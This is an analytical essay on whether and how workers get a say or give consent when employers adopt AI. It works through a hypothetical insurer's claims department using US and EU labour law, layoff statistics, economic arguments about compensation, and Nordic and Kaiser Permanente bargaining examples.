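# Workers' consent to AI and automation, and the political response when it is missing

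## Who decides when AI enters a workplace, and what counts as workers' agreement

In most workplaces, the employer decides whether to introduce AI or other automation that changes workers' jobs or replaces them. Some laws and union contracts require the employer to tell workers first, consult them, negotiate with them or, rarely, get their agreement. When employers do none of this, workers and their supporters sometimes respond politically, with votes, petitions, strikes and demands for new laws.

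A *say* means any influence workers have over a decision to bring AI into their workplace, from hearing about it to being able to stop it. *Consent* is much stronger. It means the decision may not go ahead without the agreement of someone who knows what is proposed and is free to refuse.

An invented case, discussed under real laws, helps to distinguish the two. An insurer employs 200 claims handlers, who read accident reports, ring garages and doctors, and decide what to pay. The insurer buys an AI system that can do the work of 80 of them. What the handlers can do about the purchase depends mostly on which country they work in and whether anyone represents them.

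### From no say to a veto

Handlers who want to influence the purchase will usually need someone to speak for all of them. A *union* is an organisation that workers join to negotiate with employers as a group. A *collective agreement* is the contract they negotiate, which sets pay and conditions for everyone in the jobs it covers. A *works council* also represents workers, but all the employees of a workplace elect it, whether or not they belong to a union, and its rights come from statute. German works councils, the best-known example, may not call strikes. American law has no equivalent of the works council, so in the United States representation in practice means a union.

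At the bottom of the scale, the handlers have no say. The insurer buys the system, switches it on and dismisses 80 people. The handlers can complain, resign or call a newspaper, but they have no right to see what the system does or to be told about the purchase beforehand. In the United States, the WARN Act of 1988 would probably entitle them to 60 days' warning of a layoff this large, but the insurer would not have to mention the software.

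A duty of *notice* requires the insurer to tell the handlers about the system itself, before or when it arrives. The European Union's *Directive 2002/14/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002), which sets minimum rules for informing and consulting employees, requires the employer to hand over data early enough, and in enough detail, for the employees' representatives to study it properly. The handlers can then ask an outside expert whether the system works, start looking for other jobs, or organise, but the insurer doesn't have to reply to them if the law requires only notice.

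*Consultation* also gives workers' representatives a chance to reply. Under the Directive, they can meet the employer, give an opinion and get a response with reasons. The duty covers threats to employment and substantial changes in how work is organised, and the insurer's purchase involves both. Each member state chooses whether to apply the rules to companies with at least 50 employees or to sites with at least 20, and the insurer is large enough under either threshold. Talks about changes in work organisation must take place "with a view to reaching an agreement", but agreement is only an aim, so the insurer can go ahead if the talks fail. National law may bind the representatives to confidentiality, so that they know things about the system which the other handlers do not. It may also excuse the employer from consulting at all where doing so would seriously harm the business.

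American law gives workers a say through bargaining, and only if they have a union. The leading case, *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981), concerned cleaning and maintenance staff, not automation. The company employed about 35 people at a Brooklyn nursing home and gave up the contract after a dispute with the home over its fee. It gave the workers three days' notice of their dismissal and refused their newly elected union's request to delay and talk. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the company had no duty to negotiate over the decision to leave, but did have to negotiate over the effects "in a meaningful manner and at a meaningful time". The company and the union eventually settled on severance pay.

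*Effects bargaining* of this kind would let the handlers' union negotiate severance, retraining, transfers to other departments and who is laid off first, but not the purchase itself.

*Decision bargaining* lets the union negotiate over the purchase itself. The union could propose that the system handle only small claims, that the insurer shrink the department by not replacing people who leave, or that the insurer drop the purchase. The insurer must meet the union, supply the information it needs and consider its proposals in good faith, but does not have to accept any of them. If the talks reach a deadlock, the insurer may go ahead, at the risk of a strike. How much decision bargaining helps the handlers depends on how badly a strike would hurt the insurer, and a system that can do 40 per cent of their work reduces that harm.

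US law has not settled whether employers must bargain with their unions over the decision to adopt AI. In 1981 the Supreme Court asked whether the benefit of bargaining to labour relations would outweigh the burden on the business, and it worried that a union could use the talks to stall a decision that needed speed or secrecy. But in a footnote it expressly declined to rule on automation. It also left in place its 1964 *Fibreboard* decision, which required a manufacturer to bargain before replacing its maintenance staff with a contractor who would do the same work for less. An AI system that settles an insurer's existing claims more cheaply than its staff looks a lot like that contractor. If the insurer used AI to launch a new kind of policy, the purchase would look more like a change in the direction of the business, which the Court was inclined to leave to management. Many real purchases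 will combine elements of both.

Under *codetermination*, the law gives workers' representatives a right to decide certain matters jointly with the employer, as German works councils do for some workplace technology. A deadlock typically goes to a neutral third party. The handlers could delay the insurer's system until the two sides settle how it will run, but they might not be able to save the 80 jobs, because the right covers only the matters the law lists.

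The handlers' refusal is final only if they have a *veto*. A veto also lets them bargain, and they might well accept the system in exchange for generous severance and a guarantee of work for everyone who remains.

Along most of this scale, workers have a say, but the employer does not need their consent. A worker can have notice, consultation and two rounds of bargaining and still face a system that she refused. Codetermination comes close to requiring consent, although an outside arbiter may impose a result that neither side wanted.

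The scale measures how much control workers have over the decision, not how much it hurts them. Suppose the handlers have a veto and trade it for severance and guarantees. Eighty jobs are lost, but the handlers had a say. Suppose instead that the insurer installs the same system without consulting them, but keeps all 200 and moves them to harder claims. A handler who is furious in this second case cannot be furious about displacement (the loss of a job or of paid tasks to a machine), unless she counts the easy claims she used to do. Real disputes nearly always involve both grievances, and it is hard to tell from a picket line which one people mind more.

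### When agreement counts as consent

Medical ethics offers a usable standard for judging whether workers' consent to AI is valid. Like patients considering surgery, workers must understand what is proposed, be free to refuse it, and have the authority to agree to it. An employer could point to the contract workers signed, the fact that they stayed, or a vote as evidence of consent.

Suppose an insurance claims handler signed a contract in 2019 that obliged her to use whatever systems the company introduced. She had authority to agree for herself, and if other insurers were hiring, she was reasonably free to decline. But she lacked information, since neither she nor the insurer could have described in 2019 the system that now does her work. The employer can reasonably reply that people can consent to a procedure without knowing its results, as card players do when they accept the deal, and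 that a job is largely an agreement to take direction in return for a wage. That seems right, and it makes the contract decent evidence that she agreed to let the insurer choose her tools, but much weaker evidence that she agreed to a tool that would replace her. The insurer may be entitled to end her job without her consent, and in most of the United States it can do so without giving a reason, but that entitlement is not evidence that she consented.

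If she is still at her desk a year after the system arrives, she knows what it does, but it is doubtful that she is free to refuse it, because refusing means giving up her wage. David Hume made this objection in 1748 to the theory that people consent to a government by not emigrating. He compared it to saying that a man carried onto a ship asleep accepts the captain's rule by staying aboard, when the alternative is to jump into the sea. Quitting a job is less drastic, and how much harm it does varies greatly from person to person. A 30-year-old with an offer from a rival firm does agree to something by staying, but a 58-year-old in a town with one insurer may be staying only because she needs the money. The argument that staying shows consent does not apply to the 80 at all, because they never had the option to stay.

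A vote is more promising because workers have a freedom to refuse as a group that they lack individually. One handler who refuses the system loses her job, but if 200 refuse together, the insurer has nobody to settle its claims. A union can also demand documents that no individual would get to see. In *collective consent*, workers agree through a union, a works council or a ballot, and the agreement binds everyone, including those who disagree. Under the National Labor Relations Act, the statute at issue in the nursing home case, representatives chosen by a majority speak for every worker in the group, including dissenters. Binding dissenters is also practical, because the insurer cannot easily install a department-wide system for only some handlers, and requiring unanimity would give each of the 200 a veto.

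Suppose an insurer's 200 handlers vote on a plan that will cut 80 of their jobs, and they know in advance whose jobs will go. The other 120 can outvote the 80, and may be tempted to if the insurer offers those who stay a pay rise. It is hard to see why a majority whose jobs are safe should have the authority to consent on behalf of the people losing theirs. If nobody knows who will go, each handler votes with a 40 per cent chance of losing the job, and a yes means far more. The vote is therefore fairer when people know less about their own fate, although consent is supposed to be informed. A union could ballot the threatened group separately, but that would give the 80 a veto over terms that the other 120 may badly want.

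### Agreement to what?

So far, the handlers have been deciding about the use of an AI system in their own workplace. People also object to their work or likeness being used to make such systems, and to the systems being developed at all. Agreeing to one of these three things does not mean agreeing to the others.

The insurer's archive holds years of handlers' notes and decisions, which a software vendor would want because they record how experienced people settle claims. A handler might be happy to use the finished tool and still object to having her notes go into it. Individual consent is feasible here, because the vendor can leave out one person's files. SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, negotiated protections that bar AI replicas from replacing actors without the actor's own consent, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*. That collective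 agreement gives each actor a right to refuse. Handlers would find such a right harder to win, because claims notes don't belong to one person the way a face does, and employers usually own what their staff write on the job.

AI use at work affects workers as a group, so collective agreement suits it better than individual consent. Axios reports that the union contract at ZeniMax, a video game company that Microsoft owns, requires management to notify the union and negotiate before it deploys new AI tools. This gives workers notice and bargaining, but not a veto.

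The handlers have no control over development, because someone else has already built the system when their insurer looks for one to buy. Even if they kept it out of their own office, a rival insurer could buy it, undercut their employer and put them out of work. If this kind of job loss also requires consent, that consent has to be sought before any insurer buys the system, and from more people than one company's staff.

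### How many workers have representation

Most American workers have no union to bargain for them. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026), unions represented 16.5 million wage and salary workers in 2025, or 11.2 per cent. That includes 14.7 million members and 1.8 million non-members whose jobs were covered by a union contract. The share of workers who are members has halved since 1983, from 20.1 to 10.0 per cent. Representation is much higher in government, at 36.4 per cent of employees, than in the private sector, at 6.8 per cent.

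| Occupation or industry | Share with union representation, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Education, training and library occupations | 35.9% |
| Protective service occupations, such as police and firefighters | 34.1% |
| Office and administrative support occupations | 9.9% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media occupations | 7.6% |
| Computer and mathematical occupations | 4.4% |
| Sales occupations | 3.1% |
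| Insurance industry | 1.8% |
| Finance industry | 1.1% |

These are survey estimates, and the Bureau has no October data because of a government shutdown, so the figures for the smallest groups should be treated with some caution. The insurance figure corresponds to about 48,000 people in an industry of 2.7 million. Still, only a very large error would change the conclusion for the 200 handlers. Judging by their industry, the chance that a union represents them is about one in fifty-five, and without a union, American law does not give them the bargaining steps of the scale.

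The low figure for computer occupations also matters, because AI has spread fastest there. More than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms use AI, compared with a quarter of all US establishments, according to Goldman Sachs tracker data cited in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

### AI and jobs in late 2026

The same tracker counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, an average of about 5,000 a month in a country with some 147 million wage and salary workers. The monthly totals vary widely. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, recorded 38,579 announced cuts that employers attributed to AI in May 2026, the highest month so far, and only 1,265 in October.

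These tallies depend on the reasons companies give, and they can be too low or too high. They miss hiring freezes and teams that shrink because nobody replaces the people who leave. They may also include layoffs that AI did not cause, since Axios reports that companies use AI as a pretext for layoffs to please investors. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman's own modelling put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries as of June.

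The wider American labour market is weak but not in crisis. Unemployment fell to 4 per cent in November 2026 while employers cut 6,000 jobs, according to the Associated Press' *November jobs report* (2026). Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026) reports that Goldman expects this "low-hire, low-fire" market to last another year.

Surveys in several countries have found no mass displacement of workers so far. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about AI, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment over the previous three years. For the next three years, executives expected AI to cut jobs at their firms by an average of 0.7 per cent, while employees expected it to add 0.5 per cent. The people deciding about AI were therefore more pessimistic about jobs than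 the people working with it. In December 2026 the OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, which draws on surveys in 14 countries, also found no widespread displacement, but it found a larger risk for early-career and low-skilled workers and considerable worry about job security. Among employers using AI in that survey, 39 per cent had added staff over the year and 11 per cent had cut them, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's report *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026). These figures are weak evidence that AI caused the changes in staffing, since growing firms may be more likely to buy AI.

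*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) comes closer to showing cause. It matched a Danish government survey of firms' technology to monthly payroll records, and compared each firm with the employment path it was already on. By late 2025, employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 had fallen 11 per cent further behind that path than at firms that had not adopted it. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which reduced hiring rather than laying people off. The drop was sharpest in the occupations most exposed to AI, but the gap was too small to show in national employment.

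If displacement mostly happens this way, it poses a problem for consent, because every step of the scale gives a say only to people who already have the job. Suppose the insurer dismisses nobody but stops replacing handlers who leave, until 120 remain. All 200 current handlers could approve this, fully informed and under no pressure. The people who would have filled the other 80 jobs have no employer to consult them and no union to vote in.

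## The view that employers should decide and those who lose should be compensated

The insurer's AI system also affects outsiders other than the people who would have filled its 80 vacancies. Policyholders pay less if claims cost less to settle, and the savings may create jobs for people elsewhere. None of these outsiders has a vote in the claims department. Their interests are a large part of the reason some economists, employers and judges would leave the decision with the employer.

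Defenders of this view argue that owners should choose whether to adopt a system because they put up the money and lose it if the system fails. Workers who dislike the choice are free to leave. Customers and future employees stand to gain but have no part in the bargaining, so a right to block the system would let current workers keep old jobs to the detriment of both groups. Some workers will still lose, perhaps badly, and defenders would help them through severance pay, retraining and public insurance rather than by preserving the work. On the scale of say, this view requires at most bargaining over effects, and a strict defender would not require even that.

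### What the insurer gains and what the handlers lose

Suppose the system saves the insurer $12 million, after the cost of buying and running it, and each of the 80 displaced handlers loses $90,000 in earnings. The handlers lose $7.2 million in total, which leaves a net gain of $4.8 million.

Economists call a change a *Pareto improvement* if somebody gains and nobody loses. The purchase leaves 80 handlers worse off, but it would become a Pareto improvement if the insurer paid each of them $90,000. No handler would then be poorer, at least in money, and the insurer would still be $4.8 million ahead.

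Very few large economic changes meet that standard. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a looser one. A change passes the *Kaldor-Hicks test* if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead. The insurer could pay 7.2 million out of 12 million and keep 4.8 million, so the purchase passes. It would pass even if the insurer paid nothing, because the test requires only that the winners could pay. Kaldor acknowledged this, and thought that whether to pay the losers was a political question on which economists had no special authority. The 4.8 million shows that the insurer can afford compensation, but anyone who defends the purchase on that basis still has to arrange the payment.

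The insurer stops paying 80 salaries and starts paying for a system that does the same work, while the handlers lose those salaries and, in time, earn others. If both sides count over the same years, the old salaries cancel out, and the 4.8 million gain is the handlers' new earnings minus the cost of the system. The gain therefore depends on the handlers finding decent work elsewhere, and there would be nothing to share out if none of them ever did.

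The test also counts a dollar the same whoever gets it, although 90,000 dollars matters far more to one claims handler than to thousands of shareholders who split it. Hicks argued in 1941 that a society that keeps accepting such changes will probably leave almost everyone better off eventually, because people who lose from one change gain from others. That is a serious reason to accept the test even if losers are not compensated, but it is weaker for a handler three years from retirement than for one aged 30, because the older handler has less time to gain from later changes.

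### Who takes the risk

If the system misreads accident reports and the insurer has to scrap it, the handlers will still have been paid their salaries, and the owners bear the loss. Owners get whatever remains after the firm has paid everyone else, so they have a reason to weigh the purchase carefully. It seems unwise to give the choice to people who would lose nothing by turning down a good system.

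But handlers run risks too, and theirs are harder to spread. An investor can put savings into hundreds of companies, while a handler has only one job. Much of what she knows, such as which local garages overcharge, may be worth little to another employer. The economist Margaret Blair argued in *Ownership and Control* (1995) that employees who build up such skills have invested in the firm and, like shareholders, can lose that investment.

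A defender can accept all that and still conclude that the handler needs insurance, not control. Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar, also argued in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996) that people with different interests find it slow and costly to decide things together. He thought this explained why worker-owned firms are common among lawyers, who do similar work, and rare where jobs vary. This problem applies to the handlers, since the system threatens 80 of them and may suit the other 120. But Hansmann was writing about who should own a firm, and a department can have a say in one purchase without owning the firm.

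### The freedom to leave

In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz denied that employers have any special power over workers. A manager telling an employee to type a letter, they argued, is like a shopper telling a grocer which brand of tuna to sell her, because either side can take its business elsewhere. On this view, if enough handlers could get jobs with other insurers, an employer that brought in software they hated would have to pay more to keep them, and even handlers who could never leave would benefit.

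This pressure works only on an employer that wants to keep its workers. It might well protect the handlers from a system that made their work miserable, but it doesn't help the 80, because the insurer is buying the system so that it no longer needs them. If one of them quits early, the insurer saves her severance.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson makes a deeper objection in *Private Government* (2017). For Anderson, a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying. It is private when those who take the orders have no standing to demand reasons or hold their superiors to account. Anderson argues that most American workplaces fit this description, and that employers' authority can reach what workers say and do off duty. Anderson also argues that the right to quit does not change this, just as Mussolini was still a dictator even though Italians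 could emigrate.

Anderson's complaint is that workers have no say, and it would hold even if no handler lost money. A payment of 90,000 dollars makes up the lost earnings of a handler who leaves, but it does nothing for a colleague who stays at the same pay, under a system that assigns her claims and times her phone calls and that nobody consulted her about.

The economist Tyler Cowen replied in the same volume that Anderson exaggerated how hard it is to change jobs. He argued that firms compete for staff partly by treating them decently, and that some of the rules workers resent exist to protect their colleagues. There is also evidence that workers will give up pay for control. In *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements* (2017), Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais offered applicants for call centre jobs different combinations of pay and conditions. The average applicant would give up 20 per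 cent of her wages to avoid a schedule that the employer could change at short notice. Defenders can fairly say that people who care about control can accept lower pay to get it. But if control is worth that much to workers, a calculation that counts only lost earnings understates what they lose under the insurer's system. Anderson wants workers to have some voice in how firms govern them, but she does not ask for a veto and leaves the form of that voice open.

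### The people who are not at the table

There is good evidence that consumers gain from new technology. William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers. If rival insurers buy similar systems, competition should push premiums down and pass much of the 12 million on to policyholders. The insurer may then no longer have the money to compensate its handlers, but a government can tax the people who gained, which is one reason to want public insurance as well as severance.

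The claim about future employees is weaker. Autor, Chin, Salomons and colleagues (2024) found in *New Frontiers* that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 were in kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. A ballot of the 1940 workforce could not have represented them. But they also found that automation had eroded demand for labour faster since 1980 than in the four decades before. And the small Danish firms that Bonin and colleagues followed adjusted to AI by hiring less, so the losses at those firms fell on future employees.

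Blocking automation can also do harm. The standard American example is the railway fireman, whose job was to stoke steam engines. Union agreements kept firemen on diesel locomotives for decades, until an arbitration award in 1963 let the railways phase out most of the posts on freight trains. Shippers and passengers presumably paid for some of that idle labour.

But a right to block need not end that way. If the 80 handlers could stop the purchase, the insurer could offer them any sum between 7.2 million and 12 million dollars to allow it, and both sides would be better off than without the system. Ronald Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that when bargaining costs nothing, people will trade legal rights until those rights go to their most valuable use. On that reasoning, a veto would get the 80 handlers money but save none of their jobs. Real bargaining has costs. The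 handlers cannot see the insurer's books, they have a strong reason to hold out for close to the full 12 million, and each month of talks uses up some of the savings. The case against a veto therefore depends a good deal on how long such talks take.

### When American employers must bargain

American labour law follows much of the same reasoning. Under the National Labor Relations Act, a unionised employer must bargain over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". The courts have had to decide whether this duty covers decisions that abolish jobs.

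In *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a manufacturer in Emeryville, California, had to bargain with its union over the decision to contract out maintenance work. The company had told the union four days before their contract expired that an outside contractor would take over its members' work. It expected to save about 225,000 dollars a year, largely by cutting fringe benefits, rearranging schedules and enforcing stricter quotas. The Court required bargaining because the contractor's staff would do the same work in the same plant, the company was investing no capital, and its complaint was about labour costs, which unions and employers routinely negotiate. The Court upheld an order to restart the maintenance department and reinstate the workers with back pay.

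Three justices agreed with the result but wrote separately to limit it. Justice Potter Stewart, writing for them, listed investment in labour-saving machinery among the decisions "at the core of entrepreneurial control", which an employer need not bargain over even if people lose their jobs. Stewart thus stated the employer-decides view almost in full, though not in the majority opinion. He also accepted that Congress might one day give unions or government much more control over such decisions.

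In the 1981 Brooklyn nursing home case, the U.S. Supreme Court majority quoted Stewart's opinion and built on it. Employers need not bargain over advertising, product design or financing, which affect jobs only indirectly. They must bargain over the order of layoffs, production quotas and work rules, which are almost entirely about the relationship between employer and employee. The decision to drop the nursing home contract fell in between, because it eliminated jobs but depended only on whether the contract made money. The majority weighed the benefit of bargaining against the burden and ruled for the company. The union could not change the fee that caused the dispute, since the nursing home set it. And if the union had concessions to offer, the majority thought, it could offer them in talks about the decision's effects.

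Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that the majority's test considered only management's interests and rested on speculation. Brennan pointed out that the car workers' union had recently helped Chrysler survive by accepting lower pay and benefits. Brennan also doubted that discussing the decision itself would cause much more delay or publicity, since a company already has to discuss the effects with the union. The dissent seems right about the test. As the majority worded it, workers' interest in keeping their jobs counts only to the extent that bargaining over it improves labour relations. A defender of compensation would answer that this interest belongs in the talks about effects.

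Since the Court left automation open, the insurer's lawyers would have to argue from the facts of the two cases.

| | Maintenance contractor (1964) | Nursing home (1981) | Insurer's AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the work continue? | Yes, with a contractor's staff | Not at this employer | Yes, with software |
| Why did the employer act? | Labour costs | A dispute over its fee | Labour costs |
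| Could the union offer anything useful? | Yes, cheaper labour | Very little | Yes, up to a point |
| Is there a large investment? | No | No | Depends on the system |
| What must the employer bargain over? | The decision and its effects | The effects only | Unsettled |

The main uncertainty is whether adopting a new system counts as committing capital. An insurer that spends 50 million dollars building its own system is committing capital much as Stewart had in mind. But renting software by the month is closer to what the manufacturer did in *Fibreboard*, where it paid the contractor's costs plus 2,250 dollars a month and could end the deal with 60 days' notice.

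An employer that has to bargain only over effects has a real but modest duty. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reports that the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces the Act, found that Forepeak Steel had the right to lay off its workers and shut down entirely, but broke the Act by not bargaining with their union over the economic effects. The Board's usual remedy in such cases, which dates from 1968, guarantees workers as little as two weeks' pay, whereas the maintenance workers of 1964 won their jobs back.

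### Two Canadian disputes over contract language

A union can also ask for a clause on AI in its contract, but the employer may resist even a weak one. Ontario bars hospital workers from striking, so arbitrators write the terms when talks fail. The Ontario Public Service Employees Union wanted hospitals to notify it whenever they anticipated using AI. On 17 August 2026 a three-member board chaired by Colin Johnston rejected the proposal, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). The award covers 14,000 employees at 57 hospitals. The board saw no need for the clause because the contract's article on technological change was already broad enough to cover AI.

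The hospitals' win is limited. They still have whatever duties that article already gave them, but they avoid a new duty that might have applied to plans as well as decisions. The ruling is also weak evidence of how arbitrators would treat a demand to bargain over AI, because the proposal concerned only notice and was one of about 20 non-wage issues before the board.

*Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?* (Phan Nay, 2026) quotes Crystal Braunwarth, who co-chairs the AI committee of British Columbia's labour federation, as saying that employers will not negotiate AI language because "no one knows what it is yet, and it's moving too fast". This is a union official's account of the employers' position, but the reason is reasonable, and the justices of 1981 had a similar worry about speed and flexibility. Braunwarth responds that the province's film workers have had AI protections in their contracts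 for years.

### Whether the losers get paid

The argument for compensation depends on how fully workers are compensated, and American workers who lose their jobs usually get much less than they lose. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, followed people in Pennsylvania who had spent at least six years with an employer and then left while it was cutting staff. In the long term, they lost an average of 25 per cent of their earnings a year.

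Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, added up such losses over 20 years for men who had been in their jobs for at least three years before a mass layoff. The men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old pay if national unemployment was below 6 per cent at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 per cent.

Suppose the insurer's handlers earn 75,000 dollars a year. At 1.4 years' pay, each of the 80 dismissed handlers would lose 105,000 dollars, and the purchase would still pass the Kaldor-Hicks test by 3.6 million dollars. At 2.8 years' pay, each would lose 210,000 dollars, or 16.8 million in total, and the purchase would fail. The same purchase could therefore pass in a good year and fail in a recession. With American unemployment well below 6 per cent in late 2026, the lower figure seems the better guide, although weak hiring could still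 make it hard for a dismissed handler to find work.

The men in these studies mostly lost their jobs because their firms were shrinking, so their losses may be a poor guide to AI. Bessen, Goos, Salomons and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, studied Dutch firms that invested heavily in automation. Over five years, existing workers lost only around a tenth of one year's pay on average, and benefits replaced part of that. But the average includes workers who kept their jobs, so those who left lost more. J. Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, give a reason to expect larger losses. They attributed 45 per cent of the fall in earnings after job loss in the United States to technological change, because people whose old occupations now demanded new skills moved into worse-paid ones.

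An American handler could expect to recover less than half of her 90,000 dollars. No federal law requires severance pay, but if the insurer offers two weeks' salary for each year of service, a handler with ten years behind her gets about 29,000 dollars. Unemployment benefit of 500 dollars a week for 26 weeks, the longest most states allow, adds 13,000. Some of the harm is not financial. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter found in *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009) that death rates among long-serving men were 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected in the year after they lost their jobs.

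Defenders can answer that these objections justify paying more, and that a right to block automation would be a strange substitute. Most American workers have no union to exercise such a right, while a public scheme could reach everyone. Some schemes seem to work. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied a federal programme for people aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade and taken worse-paid ones. It paid half the difference in wages for up to two years, with a maximum of $10,000. Workers who qualified found jobs sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the programme may have paid for itself. But it was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, which stopped accepting new petitions in 2022, and it never covered people who lost their jobs to software.

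Someone would also have to make the winners pay. Before the system is running, the insurer may need the handlers to help set it up and check its work, and it might pay well for their cooperation. Afterwards, neither the insurer nor the policyholders whose premiums have fallen need anything from the 80 handlers. Even workers who care only about the money therefore have a reason to want a say, because it gives them some way to collect it.

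Denmark probably comes closest to the policy defenders have in mind. Danish employers can dismiss people fairly easily, and members of unemployment insurance funds can draw up to 90 per cent of their former pay, subject to a cap, for as long as two years. But Denmark is a poor test of compensating workers without giving them a say, because a national agreement between unions and employers also provides for firms with 35 or more employees to have joint committees where managers discuss new technology with staff.

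## The view that workers should be consulted but not given a veto

Denmark's joint committees let workers give their views on new technology but leave the decision to managers. Some employers, union leaders and researchers think every workplace should do roughly the same. In their view, an employer should consult workers while it can still change its plans, and explain its decision, but should not need their agreement.

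The argument is mostly practical. Workers know things about their jobs that managers and software vendors do not, and a few weeks of talks usually cost less than a system that fails. A veto would let workers hold out for payment but would not add to what they know about the system. Consultation also partly answers Elizabeth Anderson's complaint that employees cannot demand reasons from the people who give them orders, although employees would still have to obey after being consulted.

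### What workers know

In the summer of 2024 Kaiser Permanente, a non-profit American health insurer that runs its own hospitals and clinics, began testing an AI tool on its phone advice lines. The tool rated the empathy and tone of voice of nurses and patients. One nurse quoted in The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026) said the tool "did not understand our job and would grade us wrong all the time".

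Nurses can easily list calls that a crude measure such as call length would misjudge. One nurse stayed on the line for more than an hour with a suicidal man until the police reached him. Calls through an interpreter often take half an hour. Nurses told The Markup that managers criticise them for calls longer than 15 minutes, while Kaiser says it does not assess staff on average call length. Whoever is right, a vendor could learn a lot about these calls by spending an afternoon with a few nurses.

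Suppose the insurer with 200 claims handlers would lose $5 million if its new system failed, and two months of consultation would cost it $500,000 in delayed savings. Consultation is financially worthwhile if it lowers the chance of failure by more than ten percentage points. That is plausible if the handlers have never seen the system, but much less plausible if a dozen of them have already tested it for a year.

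This calculation assumes that the handlers are candid. A handler who expects the system to replace her has little reason to help it work. She may keep quiet about a flaw and hope the system fails, or exaggerate a flaw to delay its introduction. Consultation should therefore produce better information where workers' jobs are safe, so the practical case for giving them a say depends partly on dealing with displacement separately.

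### Sweden and Norway in the 1970s

Under section 11 of Sweden's Codetermination Act of 1976, an employer must open talks with any union with which it has a collective agreement before it decides on an important change to the business or to its employees' working conditions. About nine in ten Swedish employees work under such an agreement. If local talks fail, the union can ask for talks at national level, and if those fail too, the employer decides.

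The Act is closer to consultation than its name suggests, because the employer must negotiate in earnest but does not need anyone's agreement. An employer that skips the talks may owe the union damages, but its decision normally stands. In exceptionally urgent cases, the employer may act first and negotiate afterwards. The Act gives national unions one narrow veto, which lets them block the use of an outside contractor if the arrangement would probably break the law or a collective agreement.

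A Swedish insurer would have to consult the handlers' union before signing with the vendor, while the union could still argue for a system that handled only small claims. The American company that left the Brooklyn nursing home had to discuss only what happened to its workers afterwards. Olof Palme, Sweden's prime minister in 1976, compared the Act to the introduction of universal suffrage, but Swedes have long joked that employers used to drive straight over the workers and now sound the horn first.

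Norwegian unions worked on a different problem, that workers may not know enough about a computer system to say anything useful about it. From 1971 to 1973, the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union ran a project with Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist who had helped invent object-oriented programming. Nygaard's team first planned to study companies' systems and write reports for the union, but soon decided that reports would change little and that only actions by the union and its local branches should count as results. Branches then investigated the planning and control systems that their managers were introducing, and drew up demands.

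In 1975 the national union and employer confederations signed an agreement on computer systems. Employers had to explain new systems in plain language, early enough for workers' representatives to respond before management acted. Workers could also elect a *data steward*, a colleague who specialised in the subject. But the stewards were reacting to systems that vendors had already designed. In 1981 researchers and Nordic printing unions began UTOPIA, a project in which graphic workers helped to design computer tools for newspaper production from the start.

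### How Kaiser and its unions negotiated over AI

The timing of workers' involvement was also the hardest question in a recent American negotiation between Kaiser and the Alliance of Health Care Unions. The Alliance represents about 62,000 of Kaiser's more than 240,000 employees. Kaiser and its unions set up a formal partnership in 1997, after a period of strikes and fierce competition. An early agreement under it protects workers against layoffs caused by restructuring or new technology. Since 2005, staff and managers from the same department have also met regularly in *unit-based teams* to improve how they work. More than 3,500 of these teams are active.

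*Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) gives an inside account of how the unions and management reached an agreement on AI in 2025. The researchers sat in on the main sessions, the meetings of a subgroup on AI and the unions' private discussions, but not management's. At least two of them took notes at each session they observed, and they compared their interpretations at the end of each day. They agreed not to comment until there was a settlement, and to let both sides review a draft and suggest changes.

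One of the researchers, Thomas Kochan, helped shape the agreement they studied. In autumn 2024 he suggested to the Alliance's leaders that they create an AI subgroup, and presented a framework for involving workers in defining the problem, designing the system, training staff and helping those whose jobs change. He later gave the same presentation to managers and to the subgroup, and the final agreement borrows from it. The study is good evidence of how the talks went but weaker evidence that the agreement is a good one, especially since the researchers finished it before anyone had much chance to use the new arrangements.

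The subgroup had 17 union and 17 management representatives, and two facilitators helped at each session. It met six times between May and August 2025, for two or three days at a time, and spent more than 150 hours on the talks. It used *interest-based bargaining*, in which each side explains why it wants something before anyone settles on terms. The facilitators gave the example of two people who want the same orange. The two could cut it in half, but if one wants the juice and the other wants the peel, each can have all she needs.

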